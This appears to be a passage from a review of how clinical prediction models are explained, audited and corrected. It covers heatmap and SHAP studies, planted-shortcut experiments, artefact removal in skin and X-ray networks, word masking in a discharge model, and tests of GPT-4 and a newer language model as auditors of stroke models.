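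### Information in the maps that people do not see

An explanation may fail to reveal an unsuspected shortcut because it contains no trace of the shortcut, or because people can't recognise the trace. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022), a reply to the 2022 study, separates these two possibilities. It replaced the human auditor with a program trained to judge from an explanation whether the model used a shortcut.

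The experiment used 100 models trained with a planted shortcut and 100 trained without one, all on simple computer-drawn shapes. The shortcuts were a small square in a corner, a stripe, and noise spread over the whole image. The judging program learned from the explanations of 70 models of each type, then classified explanations from the remaining 30 of each. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

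| Planted shortcut | Heatmap | Influential training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The program did much better than chance, even on some images without the shortcut. With heatmaps, its accuracy was 0.84 on shapes that lacked the square but belonged to the class that normally had it. The explanations therefore contained information about the shortcut, often in a form that Cardozo and colleagues describe as imperceptible to people.

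They also criticise the similarity scores used in 2022. On their shapes, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the test of whether a map finds a known shortcut, close to the ideal map's score of 1. Adebayo and colleagues had found scores close to zero for unrelated images, so the scale seems to depend heavily on the kind of image. This is a fair reason to distrust individual numbers in the 2022 comparison of maps, but it does not affect the ratings that people gave.

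The judging program would be of limited use to a hospital. It learned from 140 models whose faults were known, all trained for the same simple task, while a hospital usually has one model and no list of its faults. The program also reports only whether a model is faulty, so a clinician would still have to find out what the shortcut was.

### Guessing what a highlighted region means

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam suggested why doctors would struggle with heatmaps. A heatmap gives a location, but every part of an X-ray contains several things. The highlighted area of a lung may include the shadow of an infection, the edge of the heart and a texture that comes from the X-ray machine, and the doctor has to guess which of them the model used. People tend to guess the feature they would have used themselves, so a map over the right region will reassure them whether or not the model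 is sound. Ghassemi and colleagues consider thorough testing of the model a better safeguard.

The argument explains the chest drain case well, but the trial by Jabbour and colleagues points to a further problem. On average, maps that highlighted bones instead of lungs did little or nothing to alert clinicians to the faulty model. The argument would predict otherwise, because no feature in those regions is a sign of pneumonia, which leaves the doctor nothing to guess. Clinicians may have assumed that the model had detected something they didn't know about, as the reviewers in Münster caught themselves doing with curves they didn't understand. Or they may have given the map little attention beside a confident prediction. The trial can't distinguish between these possibilities.

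The best reply to Ghassemi and colleagues combines two points. First, Cinà and colleagues argue that having to guess what a highlighted input means is largely specific to images, since an input such as a glucose level already has a meaning. The concept test is similar in that the user names the feature before the program measures it. Second, a guess is a good start for an audit if someone then tests it. DeGrave's team could move the marker and see what happened, so it did not have to assume what a highlighted corner meant.

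This reply works for auditors, and Ghassemi and colleagues had accepted that explanations are useful for auditing. It is much less useful to a doctor who has one patient and a few minutes. Naming an input makes clear what the model used but not why the input matters, as the asthma effect in the pneumonia model demonstrates. An experiment with planted flaws could test whether clinicians detect faults more often from SHAP plots of named measurements than from heatmaps, but the best-known recent experiment on SHAP plots measured something else.

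### Accuracy when the advice is always right

Some experiments that seem to favour explanations could not have measured whether clinicians detect bad advice, because participants received none. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 222 physicians diagnosed patients from chest X-rays. Some were radiologists, and others were specialists in internal or emergency medicine, who have less training in reading images. Every case came with correct diagnostic advice. The researchers varied whether marks on the X-ray showed where the problem was, and whether a label attributed the advice to an AI system or to an experienced radiologist.

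With the marks, the internal and emergency physicians were 5.7 per cent more accurate (p = 0.042) and the radiologists 3.4 per cent (p = 0.120). Only the first p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and only just, but this is weak evidence that the benefit differed between the groups, and the statistical model had no term to test this. The results also come from only six of the eight cases, since one patient had nothing to mark and a technical fault removed the marks from another.

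The marks probably did help physicians find what the advice described, which is a real benefit for a doctor without a radiologist nearby. But a physician who accepted every piece of advice without looking at a single X-ray would have scored 100 per cent, so this design cannot separate accuracy from willingness to follow advice. The effect of the label supports this reading. Across all participants, accuracy was higher when the label named an AI system as the source, although the label contained no information about the patient. With that label, radiologists also rated their confidence in their diagnoses 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale.

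Gaube and colleagues specify "correct" advice in their title, and they cite earlier research in which explanations increased reliance on advice even when it was wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is likewise limited to cases in which the advice was correct, and its researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could impair participants' performance.

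Even if a study mixes good and bad advice, reporting only doctors' average accuracy doesn't show whether they are better at spotting the model's mistakes. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 90 per cent of patients. Doctors follow 60 per cent of its right answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones, and otherwise give the opposite answer. They are correct 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58 per cent of the time. If an explanation persuades them to follow 80 per cent of both, their accuracy rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent, but they also accept 80 per cent of the model's mistakes instead of 60. To show better checking, a study would have to find that doctors followed fewer of the wrong answers without also rejecting more of the right ones.

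Recent evidence suggests that even on average, saliency maps improve accuracy only slightly. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias. It reports that in one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were correct 82.5 per cent of the time without AI, 87.7 per cent with a model's predictions and 88.5 per cent when they also saw saliency maps. They completed the three conditions in that order, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The 0.8-point gain from adding saliency maps was not statistically significant, and was similar to the 1.5 points that heatmaps added when the model was sound in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues.

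### More trust and more advice followed

The most informative recent experiment on SHAP plots for health records appeared in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. In it, 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations made a decision about each written case, received a program's recommendation, and could then change their decision. The recommendation came alone, with a SHAP plot, or with a SHAP plot and an explanation in clinical language. Every participant saw all three formats, in varying order, with six cases for each.

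The researchers measured the weight of advice, which is normally defined as follows:

weight of advice = (final decision − first decision) / (recommendation − first decision)

If a surgeon plans to order two units of blood, the program recommends six, and the surgeon settles on five, the weight is (5 − 2)/(6 − 2), or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely.

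| Measure | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice, fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Weight of advice, residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |
| "I felt very confident using the system", out of 5 | 2.75 | 3.30 | 3.49 |

The increase in the weight of advice was statistically significant for faculty and residents but not for fellows. It was also not significant among doctors in surgical departments, whose weights were 0.48, 0.50 and 0.58. Ratings of trust and of satisfaction with the explanation rose in all three grades. Overall, doctors were more willing to accept the program's advice with a clinical explanation than with a SHAP plot, which matters for hospitals where staff ignore a good program.

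None of this measures auditing, because the formula does not include the right answer. Suppose the patient in the example needs two units, as the surgeon first thought, and the recommendation of six is wrong. The surgeon would end up at about 3.4 units using the faculty's weight for a bare result (0.34), and at about 4.9 using the weight with both explanations (0.73). A higher weight moves doctors closer to the advice whether it is good or bad. An explanation that helped them audit would raise the weight for sound recommendations and lower it for faulty ones, so a study would have to include both kinds and report them separately.

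Clinicians' acceptance of a model's explanations does not show that they would notice a fault in the model, though researchers sometimes present it as conclusive. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (2026), 12 cardiologists read reports that used SHAP values and text from a language model to explain a program that detects abnormal heart rhythms. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust, and nine would have been comfortable using the program as a diagnostic aid. The paper calls this a strong validation of its explanations, although a note beside the results says that the survey was formative and not a clinical validation. The cardiologists rated reports on representative normal and abnormal heartbeats. The survey could have produced the same result if someone had planted a shortcut in the program and the reports had still looked plausible.

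Interviews help explain why plausible explanations are so persuasive. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), professionals who care for heart patients generally liked SHAP plots, and many said the plots agreed with their clinical experience. One expected a blood marker of heart strain to come first and approved because "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance". Another said they did not know what a SHAP value was, though a short explanation cleared up most such confusion.

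Checking whether an explanation agrees with clinical experience is a reasonable first step, and a plot that contradicts experience is worth investigating. But this check can reveal only faults that look odd, and the asthma effect and the chest drain can both look normal in an explanation. A clinician who approves an explanation because it is familiar has compared the model with their own expectations. In these experiments, researchers planted the flaws, so they knew the flaws were there regardless of what anyone expected. Researchers have since used planted flaws to test language models as auditors too, but detecting a fault does little for patients unless someone can then correct it.

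## Correcting a model after the audit

An editor can correct an additive model by redrawing a curve, but correcting a neural network requires further training or changes to its internal computations. Many audits, including that of the five skin cancer classifiers, end without correcting the model. Two recent studies did correct their models. In one, developers reduced the influence of objects such as plasters on image classifiers. In the other, they hid telltale words from a model that processes surgical notes.

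### Finding an artefact nobody has named

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) trained networks on four medical datasets. Each dataset contained artefacts, features that a network could use as shortcuts. Some artefacts were already in the data, and the team added others to measure the effect of a repair exactly.

| Data | Task | Artefacts already present | Planted artefact |
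|---|---|---|---|
| 25,331 skin images | Eight kinds of lesion | Plasters, rulers, pen marks, reflections | Black circle, as if seen through a microscope, in 20% of melanomas |
| 10,662 images of the digestive tract | Disease or no disease | Insertion tubes, mainly without disease | Timestamp in 10% of images with disease |
| 28,878 chest X-rays | Enlarged heart or not | Pacemakers, mainly with an enlarged heart | Extra brightness in 10% of films with an enlarged heart |
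| 21,837 heart tracings | 23 heart conditions | None studied | Constant signal in one lead, in 50% of tracings with a thickened left ventricle |

Because the plasters appear beside harmless moles, a network can learn to treat a plaster as a sign that a lesion is harmless, and then miss a melanoma that has a plaster next to it.

The search for artefacts covers one diagnosis at a time. For each image, a program works backwards from the prediction and gives each internal unit of the network a share of the credit. It then compares every pair of images by these shares and draws a map that places images close together if the network classified them in a similar way. A separate cluster suggests that the network classified those images in an unusual way. Among the harmless moles, one such cluster consisted of images with plasters.

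Clustering ordinary heatmaps works less well, because it finds only artefacts that appear in roughly the same place each time. Pahde and colleagues show that this approach found the black circle but scattered the images with rulers across the map. Even the better method can miss an artefact that is too common to stand out. Half of the tracings from patients with a thickened ventricle contained the planted signal, so the network's use of it looked normal.

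The team therefore also examined the model's internal units, looking at the images in which each unit mattered most. *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of hand X-rays, found that a model estimating children's bone age used the lead letter "L" that marks the left hand. The dataset shows all hands at a similar size, so the letter looks larger beside a younger child's hand. Inspecting the units exposed this shortcut, which clustering the images missed.

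### From one cluster to every affected image

A person then has to decide whether the model's unusual way of reaching a prediction is wrong, since it could be a sound way of recognising a rare form of the disease. Anyone can tell that a plaster on the skin or a letter on an X-ray is irrelevant to the diagnosis, but other findings need a dermatologist. Pahde and colleagues list a bluish tint among the artefacts that affected melanoma predictions, but a blue-white veil is also a recognised sign of melanoma. If the tint came from the lesions rather than the camera, removing its influence would make the model worse.

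Once someone has labelled the images in the cluster, the program looks for others like them. It fits a simple classifier that separates the network's internal activations, the numbers its units produce, for images with and without plasters. This gives a direction **h** in the space of activations, which is also the basis of the concept test used in the planted-flaw experiments. Each remaining image x gets a score:

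s(x) = **h** · **a**(x)

Here **a**(x) is the list of activations for that image. Suppose a network has two units and **h** is (0.8, 0.6). An image with activations (2, 1) scores 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2, while one with (0.1, 0.2) scores 0.2. The person inspects the highest-scoring images, corrects the labels and has the program fit the direction again. They repeat this until the labels stop changing.

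For plasters, the ranking's average precision was at least 0.98 (1 is perfect) in both of the older types of network the team tested. In one of them, VGG16, using the single best unit instead of a direction gave between 0.29 and 0.44. Pacemakers were harder to find, with an average precision in VGG16 between 0.16 and 0.87, depending on the layer the activations came from.

The team evaluated these rankings against earlier researchers' labels for plasters, rulers and pacemakers. Some high-scoring images without a label contained a ruler or a pacemaker, so the method can also correct a dataset's labels.

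### Four ways to reduce the influence

Pahde and colleagues compared two methods that train the network further with two that leave its weights alone. One training method, Right for the Right Reasons, adds a penalty for sensitivity to the artefact's pixels:

loss = prediction error + λ × Σ (mᵢ × ∂ log f/∂xᵢ)²

The mask mᵢ is 1 for pixels on the artefact and 0 elsewhere, and the slope measures how much the output f changes with pixel i. A larger λ makes the network rely less on the artefact but may also suppress useful features. This method needs a mask for each image, and the program can draw the masks from the direction **h**. The method can't correct for a change in brightness, because such a change has no location to mask.

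The other training method penalises the network if its output changes when the activations move along **h**. It needs no mask, so it also works for brightness.

The remaining methods subtract the artefact while the network is running. In the invented example, if clean images score 0.2 on average, the program subtracts 2 × **h** from the activations (2, 1). This leaves (0.4, −0.2), which scores 0.2. But if the first unit also responds to dark pigment, the subtraction also removes some information about the pigment. Pahde and colleagues call this collateral damage. A "reactive" version limits the damage by subtracting only for certain images, such as those that seem to contain the artefact.

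Subtracting an artefact's direction can stop working if the network is trained further. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that the network may learn to represent the artefact along a new direction, which the subtraction does not remove.

### Accuracy before and after the repair

To measure the repairs, the team tested each network on clean images and again after adding the planted artefact to images of every class. These are the accuracies for ResNet50, a common image network:

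| Method | Skin, clean | Skin, with circle | Digestive tract, clean | Digestive tract, with timestamp | Chest, clean | Chest, brightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 87% | 28% | 97% | 62% | 81% | 44% |
| Penalty on the artefact's pixels | 84% | 51% | 97% | 82% | – | – |
| Penalty along the direction | 86% | 76% | 97% | 96% | 82% | 79% |
| Subtraction from every image | 82% | 59% | 83% | 92% | 72% | 76% |
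| Reactive subtraction | 87% | 60% | 97% | 92% | 81% | 76% |

Before correction, the black circle made the skin network label 85 per cent of the other lesions as melanoma. The penalty along the direction removed most of the effect on all three collections and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most one point. Subtraction from every image did more harm, especially in VGG16, where accuracy on clean skin images fell from 85 to 42 per cent. The reactive version kept accuracy at 84 per cent.

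The penalty on pixels may have done less well because it controls the slope only at the training images. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) explain that a tiny change to the masked pixels can alter that slope drastically. Their version penalises the largest slope found near each image. They report about 20 per cent fewer misclassifications than with earlier methods, and say that masks for a fifth of the training examples can be enough.

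### An internal score of zero

Checking a repair by looking inside the network, instead of testing its answers, can mislead developers. In a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, measured sensitivity to the artefact fell to zero on all three image collections after the penalty along the direction. Yet the model's accuracy rose only from 27 to 31 per cent on skin images with the circle, and it stayed at 42 per cent on digestive tract images with the timestamp.

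The penalty flattened the network's response along the same direction the team used to measure sensitivity. The artefact could presumably still affect the prediction in other ways.

The opposite happened with the heart tracings. Subtraction cut false diagnoses of a thickened ventricle on affected tracings from 43 to 2 per cent, but the internal measure of reliance on the signal rose slightly. Overall accuracy rose only from 94 to 96 per cent, so it also failed to show most of the improvement. A hospital should ask how many wrong diagnoses an artefact causes before and after the repair, because neither other measure reliably reflects this.

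### Plasters and coloured patches

Unlike the 2025 study, the 2023 study gives before-and-after figures for real plasters. Its researchers cut plasters out of some skin images, pasted them onto others, and retrained the last layers of three networks with a penalty on the plaster's pixels.

| Network | Accuracy with pasted plasters | Accuracy on original images | Share of the explanation on the plaster |
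|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.5% → 74.4% | 80.1% → 78.0% | 45.5% → 14.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 76.8% → 77.1% | 83.3% → 83.4% | 33.1% → 30.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 80.1% → 80.1% | 85.4% → 84.6% | 45.6% → 34.5% |

These gains are much smaller than those for the planted artefacts. A pasted plaster can cover part of the lesion, so even a sound model would lose some accuracy, and these figures can't show how much of the shortcut remains. The figures also average over all diagnoses, although the main danger is that the model classifies a melanoma as harmless.

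*S²COPE* (2026) tests a correction for the coloured patches that appear beside benign lesions in many skin images. A program described the patches in words such as "orange circular marker" without being told what to look for. The researchers then removed the images it flagged and retrained the final classifier. Before the repair, adding a patch caused errors on 74.9 per cent of the malignant images that the classifier had previously got right. Afterwards, the figure was still 59.9 per cent, perhaps partly because the filter had missed about one in six of the images with patches.

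A correction can narrow the accuracy gap between affected and clean images while making the model less accurate on clean ones. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026), a skin-image model was 87.5 per cent accurate on images with patches and 61.5 per cent on clean ones, because the patches revealed the correct answer. Researchers fine-tuned it on 20 images after covering the patches with skin from elsewhere in the same image. The gap shrank from 26 to 11.5 percentage points, but accuracy on clean images fell to 53 per cent.

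A model may also need to unlearn several artefacts. The 2023 team corrected VGG-16 for pen marks, plasters and rulers in turn, keeping each earlier penalty in place so the network wouldn't relearn the old shortcut. Accuracy on images with rulers rose from 68.7 to 71.8 per cent, and accuracy on the original images barely changed.

### Masking words in surgical notes

A model can use words in clinical notes as shortcuts, just as it can use a plaster in a photograph. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) points out that notes may contain care plans and expected discharge dates, so a model can score well by picking up what staff have already decided.

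Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, studied 1,956 planned spine operations at one American hospital. In 438 cases, the patient went home the day after surgery. The team took BioClinicalBERT, a language model others had already trained on clinical text, and trained it further to predict next-day discharge from the notes.

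The team then calculated SHAP values for the words in the training notes. Words such as "discharge" and "dc" ranked among the strongest reasons for predicting a next-day discharge. Their procedure, AuditBERT-Discharge, replaces a word with a blank marker only if it ranks near the top and appears on a prepared list of discharge-related terms. The team retrained the same model on the masked notes with identical settings.

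The paper's table also includes models that used coded data, such as procedures and laboratory results, instead of notes. The last column here shows the best of these models, a set of decision trees.

| Measure | Notes, before masking | Notes, after masking | Coded data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Precision | 61% | 66% | 69% |
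| Recall | 68% | 57% | 62% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.093 | 0.071 | 0.042 |

Cho and colleagues write that masking did not consistently improve discrimination, and both measures of discrimination fell in this comparison. For every 100 patients who went home the next day, the retrained model identified 57 instead of 68, but its false alarms fell from about 43 to 29. The model using coded data did better than either version on every measure except recall, so a hospital that only wanted a forecast would have little reason to use the notes.

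The claim that calibration improved rests mainly on the Brier score. A model is well calibrated if, among patients given a 30 per cent chance of discharge, about 30 per cent go home. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the patient goes home and 0 if not. For a patient who stays, a prediction of 0.9 gives a squared gap of 0.81, and a prediction of 0.6 gives 0.36.

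The score reflects discrimination as well as calibration. Since discrimination got slightly worse, better calibration plausibly explains the improvement. But rescaling the original model's overconfident probabilities might have achieved the same improvement without masking anything. The paper also gives no confidence intervals or test set size. If the test set held a fifth of the patients, the fall in recall would be about ten people.

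### Did the model stop using the words?

Cho and colleagues masked only the training notes, so that any difference would reflect what the model had learned rather than evidence missing from the test notes. This is reasonable, but as with the asthma edit, test data that still contain the shortcut favour the model that uses it. The lower AUC therefore does not prove that the repair did harm.

A more direct test would be to delete the words from the test notes and compare each model's predictions before and after. If the repair worked, the original model's predictions should change a lot and the retrained model's very little. The study doesn't include this test. Its researchers report that SHAP gave the words much less weight after retraining, but they give no figures.

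The blank markers may have caused some of the fall in recall. They replaced discharge words, so they probably appeared most often in the notes of patients about to leave, and the model could have learned to treat a marker as a sign of discharge. If so, it would have missed some of those patients in the test notes, which had no markers. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that markers could become a signal and that they did not try masking random words for comparison.

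Masking one word can also leave its meaning in the surrounding words. In the paper's example, the procedure hides only "tomorrow" in the note "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled", so a model can still learn a good deal from "likely home".

The choice of notes may have created another shortcut. For patients who left the day after surgery, the team used only notes from the day of the operation. For the others, it excluded notes from the day before discharge onwards, so the data for someone who stayed a week would include notes written after the day of surgery. Elsewhere, the paper describes all the notes as coming from the day of surgery. If later notes remained, any mention of a second day in hospital would reveal which group the patient was in, and masking discharge words would not remove that clue. A hospital also could not apply this rule for choosing notes to new patients, because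 it depends on when they leave.

### The expert's part in each repair

Cho and colleagues accept that some of the masked words may express legitimate planning. A surgeon who writes that a patient will probably go home tomorrow has examined the patient and is writing before the discharge. That opinion is useful evidence for a manager who needs to know how many beds will be free, but a surgeon who wants help judging whether the patient is ready would only be getting their own view back. Whether to remove the word's influence depends on the model's purpose, as with the asthma effect.

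In the discharge study, someone used their judgement to list terms before the search. The paper does not identify who wrote the list, although two of its authors work in neurosurgery. Only listed words could be masked, so any highly ranked word that nobody had suspected stayed in the notes. A clinician could have read the top-ranked words first and decided which to mask, and might also have noticed that "dc" can mean "discontinue", as in an order to stop a drug.

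Pahde and colleagues had a person judge the results after the search, so that person could recognise an artefact nobody had listed. This takes more work, because someone has to inspect the clusters, check the retrieved images and decide what the model should unlearn. They say developers and domain experts should ideally do this work together, but they do not describe a dermatologist taking part, even for the bluish tint.

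## Language models as auditors of clinical prediction models

In most audits so far, a person supplied the medical knowledge. Doctors questioned the asthma rule, and someone had to list the discharge words before a program could mask them. A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text, including far more medical writing than any one reviewer has read, and it can examine a prediction model in minutes. Several researchers have therefore proposed that it could do the part of an audit that needs a clinician.

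### GPT-4 reads the pneumonia curves

Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) were the first to try this idea, in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, using the pneumonia data. They fitted an additive model to the data and gave the model's curves to GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest language model at the time. They wrote each curve as a text list of ranges, with the amount each range adds to the log-odds. The whole model was too long for GPT-4 to process at once, so GPT-4 went through one curve at a time, listed anything that contradicted medical expectations, and then ranked the list.

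The ranking had six entries, and asthma was not among them. One entry was that the risk fell when creatinine rose above about 5, and GPT-4 offered two possible explanations, a shortage of such patients or more aggressive treatment. This entry was worth investigating, since the later study of intensive care records found a similar dip near the levels at which doctors start dialysis. GPT-4 was wrong to list as surprising that the risk fell as blood pressure rose, because low blood pressure is a well-known danger sign in pneumonia.

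GPT-4 also misread the scale. When asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old, it converted the age term of 0.29 to a probability and answered 57.2 per cent, which the researchers marked as correct. But the age term is only one part of the sum that determines the risk, and only about 11 per cent of the patients died. Adding the starting value of −2.20 from the 2015 pneumonia model gives a total of −1.91, or a risk of about 13 per cent.

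In a follow-up, *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) tested simpler skills. They report that GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly from curves and found the largest jump in 27 of 31. To check whether GPT-4 was describing the curve it was given or one it remembered, they swapped the values for men and women in a model of Titanic survival. GPT-4 reported that being male increased the chance of survival and added that this was counterintuitive.

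The older GPT-3.5 was less reliable. When the 2023 team asked it for surprises in a pneumonia model without supplying the model, it invented five and explained them. GPT-4, given the same request, replied that it had no graphs to interpret. A clinician rated the creatinine answer as accurate and potentially useful, but this was one opinion on one answer. Bordt and colleagues advise treating such answers as hypotheses for experts to verify. Neither study counted how many real faults GPT-4 missed.

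### Thirty-two stroke models, 24 with a planted flaw

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) made that count possible by planting the faults themselves, as other researchers had done to test human users. They used the public records of the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. Their models used 25 facts recorded at enrolment, such as age, drowsiness and blood pressure, to predict whether a patient would be dead within six months, or either dead or dependent on others.

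For each of the two outcomes, Liu and Yang trained a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine, a set of decision trees and a neural network. All eight models had AUCs between 0.789 and 0.794. They then made three copies of each model and added one flaw to each copy, which gave 24 flawed models. They called the original eight clean, although a model fitted to real patients' data may have faults of its own.

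The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a much newer OpenAI model. It could only write short programs that submitted invented patients to the audited model and received the predicted log-odds. It had no access to the weights, the curves or any patient records. The prompt described the inputs and asked Astra to explain the model, list its problems and list any unexpected relationships. It did not mention that anyone had planted flaws. Astra audited each model three times in separate sessions, for a total of 96 audits with a median length of 16 minutes.

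An auditor that can run code might find the planted flaw by inspecting the program that contains it. Before the first audit, Liu and Yang found that their tool's error messages would have revealed the added layer, and they fixed this. Afterwards they checked the record of every program Astra had submitted and found no attempt to look inside a model.

### The three kinds of flaw

One kind of flaw lowered the log-odds by 1.0 for a subgroup, such as women who had lost half their field of vision. For a patient with a true risk of 30 per cent, the flawed model would predict about 14 per cent. Another kind was an abrupt step, as in one model that added 1.0 to the log-odds for everyone over 69. A risk of 20 per cent just below that age became 40 per cent just above it.

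The remaining kind reversed the effect of a known risk factor:

f′(x) = f(x) − 2 × (f(x) − f(x_ref))

Here f(x) is the clean model's log-odds for a patient, and x_ref is the same patient without the risk factor. In an invented example, the clean model gives a drowsy patient log-odds of −0.5 and would give −1.5 if the patient were alert, so drowsiness adds 1.0. The flawed model subtracts twice that amount, which lowers the drowsy patient's log-odds to −2.5. The predicted risk falls from 38 to 8 per cent, below the 18 per cent for an alert patient. The flawed model therefore treats drowsiness as protective, which is a stronger form of the asthma problem.

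A program checked whether Astra had found each flaw, using rules fixed in advance. For a reversal, Astra had to name the right input. For a step, it had to name the right input, the right direction and roughly the right position. For a subgroup, the patients it described had to overlap sufficiently with the planted group.

| Planted flaw | Audits in which Astra found it | Models in which a script found it |
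|---|---|---|
| Subgroup with risk set too low | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Reversed risk factor | 21 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Abrupt step | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| All | 69 of 72 | 24 of 24 |

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits (96 per cent, with a confidence interval of 80 to 99 per cent). The interval is wide because the three audits of each model always had the same result, so the effective sample is 24 models rather than 72 independent audits. Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful audits.

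Three times, the language model missed the reversed effect of visuospatial disorder (trouble judging where things are), the smallest of the planted reversals. The input added 0.29 to the log-odds in the clean model and subtracted about as much in the flawed one. The asthma term in the pneumonia model was smaller still, at about −0.22. One missed flaw is not enough to establish a detection limit, but the test gives little reassurance that the language model would catch a fault as small as the asthma one that made the pneumonia case famous.

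### The script that found all 24

Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary program for the same task. It searched for subgroups, looked for large steps and checked whether any of ten established risk factors lowered the predicted risk. It found every planted flaw, and all 45 of its reports passed the check applied to Astra's.

Liu and Yang acknowledge that the script had an unfair advantage. They wrote it knowing which kinds of flaw to look for, and it measured problems in the same way as the check used to judge its findings. They also had to improve its search before the audits began, because an early version found no planted subgroups in a trial run. Astra, by contrast, had to devise its own search each time.

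Still, the comparison suggests that the test required little medical knowledge. A program can find a large step or an odd subgroup without any. Only the reversals required the auditor to know which way an effect should run, and for those the script needed just a list of ten risk factors, which a stroke doctor could write in a few minutes. Astra found seven of the eight reversals without being given such a list.

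### Why most of the reported problems failed the check

Astra also reported many problems that nobody had planted. The 96 audits produced 1,132 reports, of which a program could check 1,089 against the audited model. A reported step or subgroup passed if the model's average behaviour changed by at least 0.25 in the stated direction, enough to raise a 20 per cent risk to 24 per cent. A reported reversal passed if the risk factor lowered the predicted risk on average. Of the 1,089 reports checked, 655 (60 per cent) failed, whereas Liu and Yang had expected at most a tenth to fail.

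They then looked at what the failed reports described:

| Reported problem | Checkable | Passed | Real but smaller than 0.25 | True for some patients only | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

Most of the failures were small steps that did exist in the audited model. Decision trees and explainable boosting machines build their predictions out of steps, so an auditor who tests enough values will find dozens. Astra listed about 20 problems per audit for these two kinds of model and 1.5 for the logistic regressions, whose curves are smooth. It usually measured the steps correctly but should not have listed them, because the prompt defined a problem as something a careful clinical reviewer would want corrected.

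This sorting is more lenient towards Astra than the original check, and Liu and Yang chose its categories after seeing the results. Even so, 164 reports, or 15 per cent of those checked, described something that the program could not find in the model.

The reports of a wrong direction deserve more attention than their number suggests, because they depend most on medical knowledge. Only 22 of 113 passed. At least 21 of the 22 must have been the planted reversals, because Astra found a reversal in 21 audits. Almost all its other claims that an established risk factor worked backwards were false of the model's average behaviour, although 29 held for some patients.

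Astra also raised many false alarms when a model had no planted flaw. It listed a mean of 17.3 problems for a clean model, compared with 10.0 for a flawed one, and it listed none in only 3 of the 24 audits of clean models. The first problem on the list was dependable for flawed models, but in the audits of clean models it passed the check in only 6 and could not be found in the model in 11. A hospital doesn't know in advance whether its model is flawed, so it cannot tell whether the first item is a serious fault.

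### Six hundred and one surprises

Liu and Yang also asked whether an unexpected relationship in a model might be a discovery. They had trained the models on patients enrolled up to March 1995 and set aside 7,686 later patients. In the clean models, Astra found 601 relationships that were not on the list of established risk factors. A relationship held if it appeared in the later patients in the same direction, after adjustment for the other inputs, and was too strong to attribute to chance.

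Of the 601, 68 (11 per cent) held. Random guesses at a pair of inputs and a direction held 6 per cent of the time, so guessing alone might have produced about half of Astra's successes. A program that scanned the training data with standard regression did better, with 28 of its 101 candidates (28 per cent) holding, but it listed only its strongest candidates, while Astra listed everything it found unexpected.

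The comparison is fairer if relationships that fail the same test in the training data are discarded first. Of those that remained, 33 per cent of Astra's and 30 per cent of the scan's held, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If each relationship is counted once per outcome, 19 of Astra's passed both tests, and the scan had also found 16 of those. Astra had also assigned each relationship a probability, but these probabilities only weakly predicted which relationships would hold.

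Astra wrote a formula to imitate each model, and on average these formulas accounted for 97.6 per cent of the variation in the model's predictions, so the low rate does not mean that Astra misread the models. But much of what a flexible model learns is noise, and an accurate description of the model includes it. The typical formula also had 128 terms, too many for a clinician to take in at a glance.

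### How far the stroke result reaches

The test covers one language model and one dataset, a famous public trial whose published results Astra may have been trained on. Liu and Yang added large flaws to finished models, but real faults usually come from the training data and may be mixed up with legitimate effects, as the asthma pattern was.

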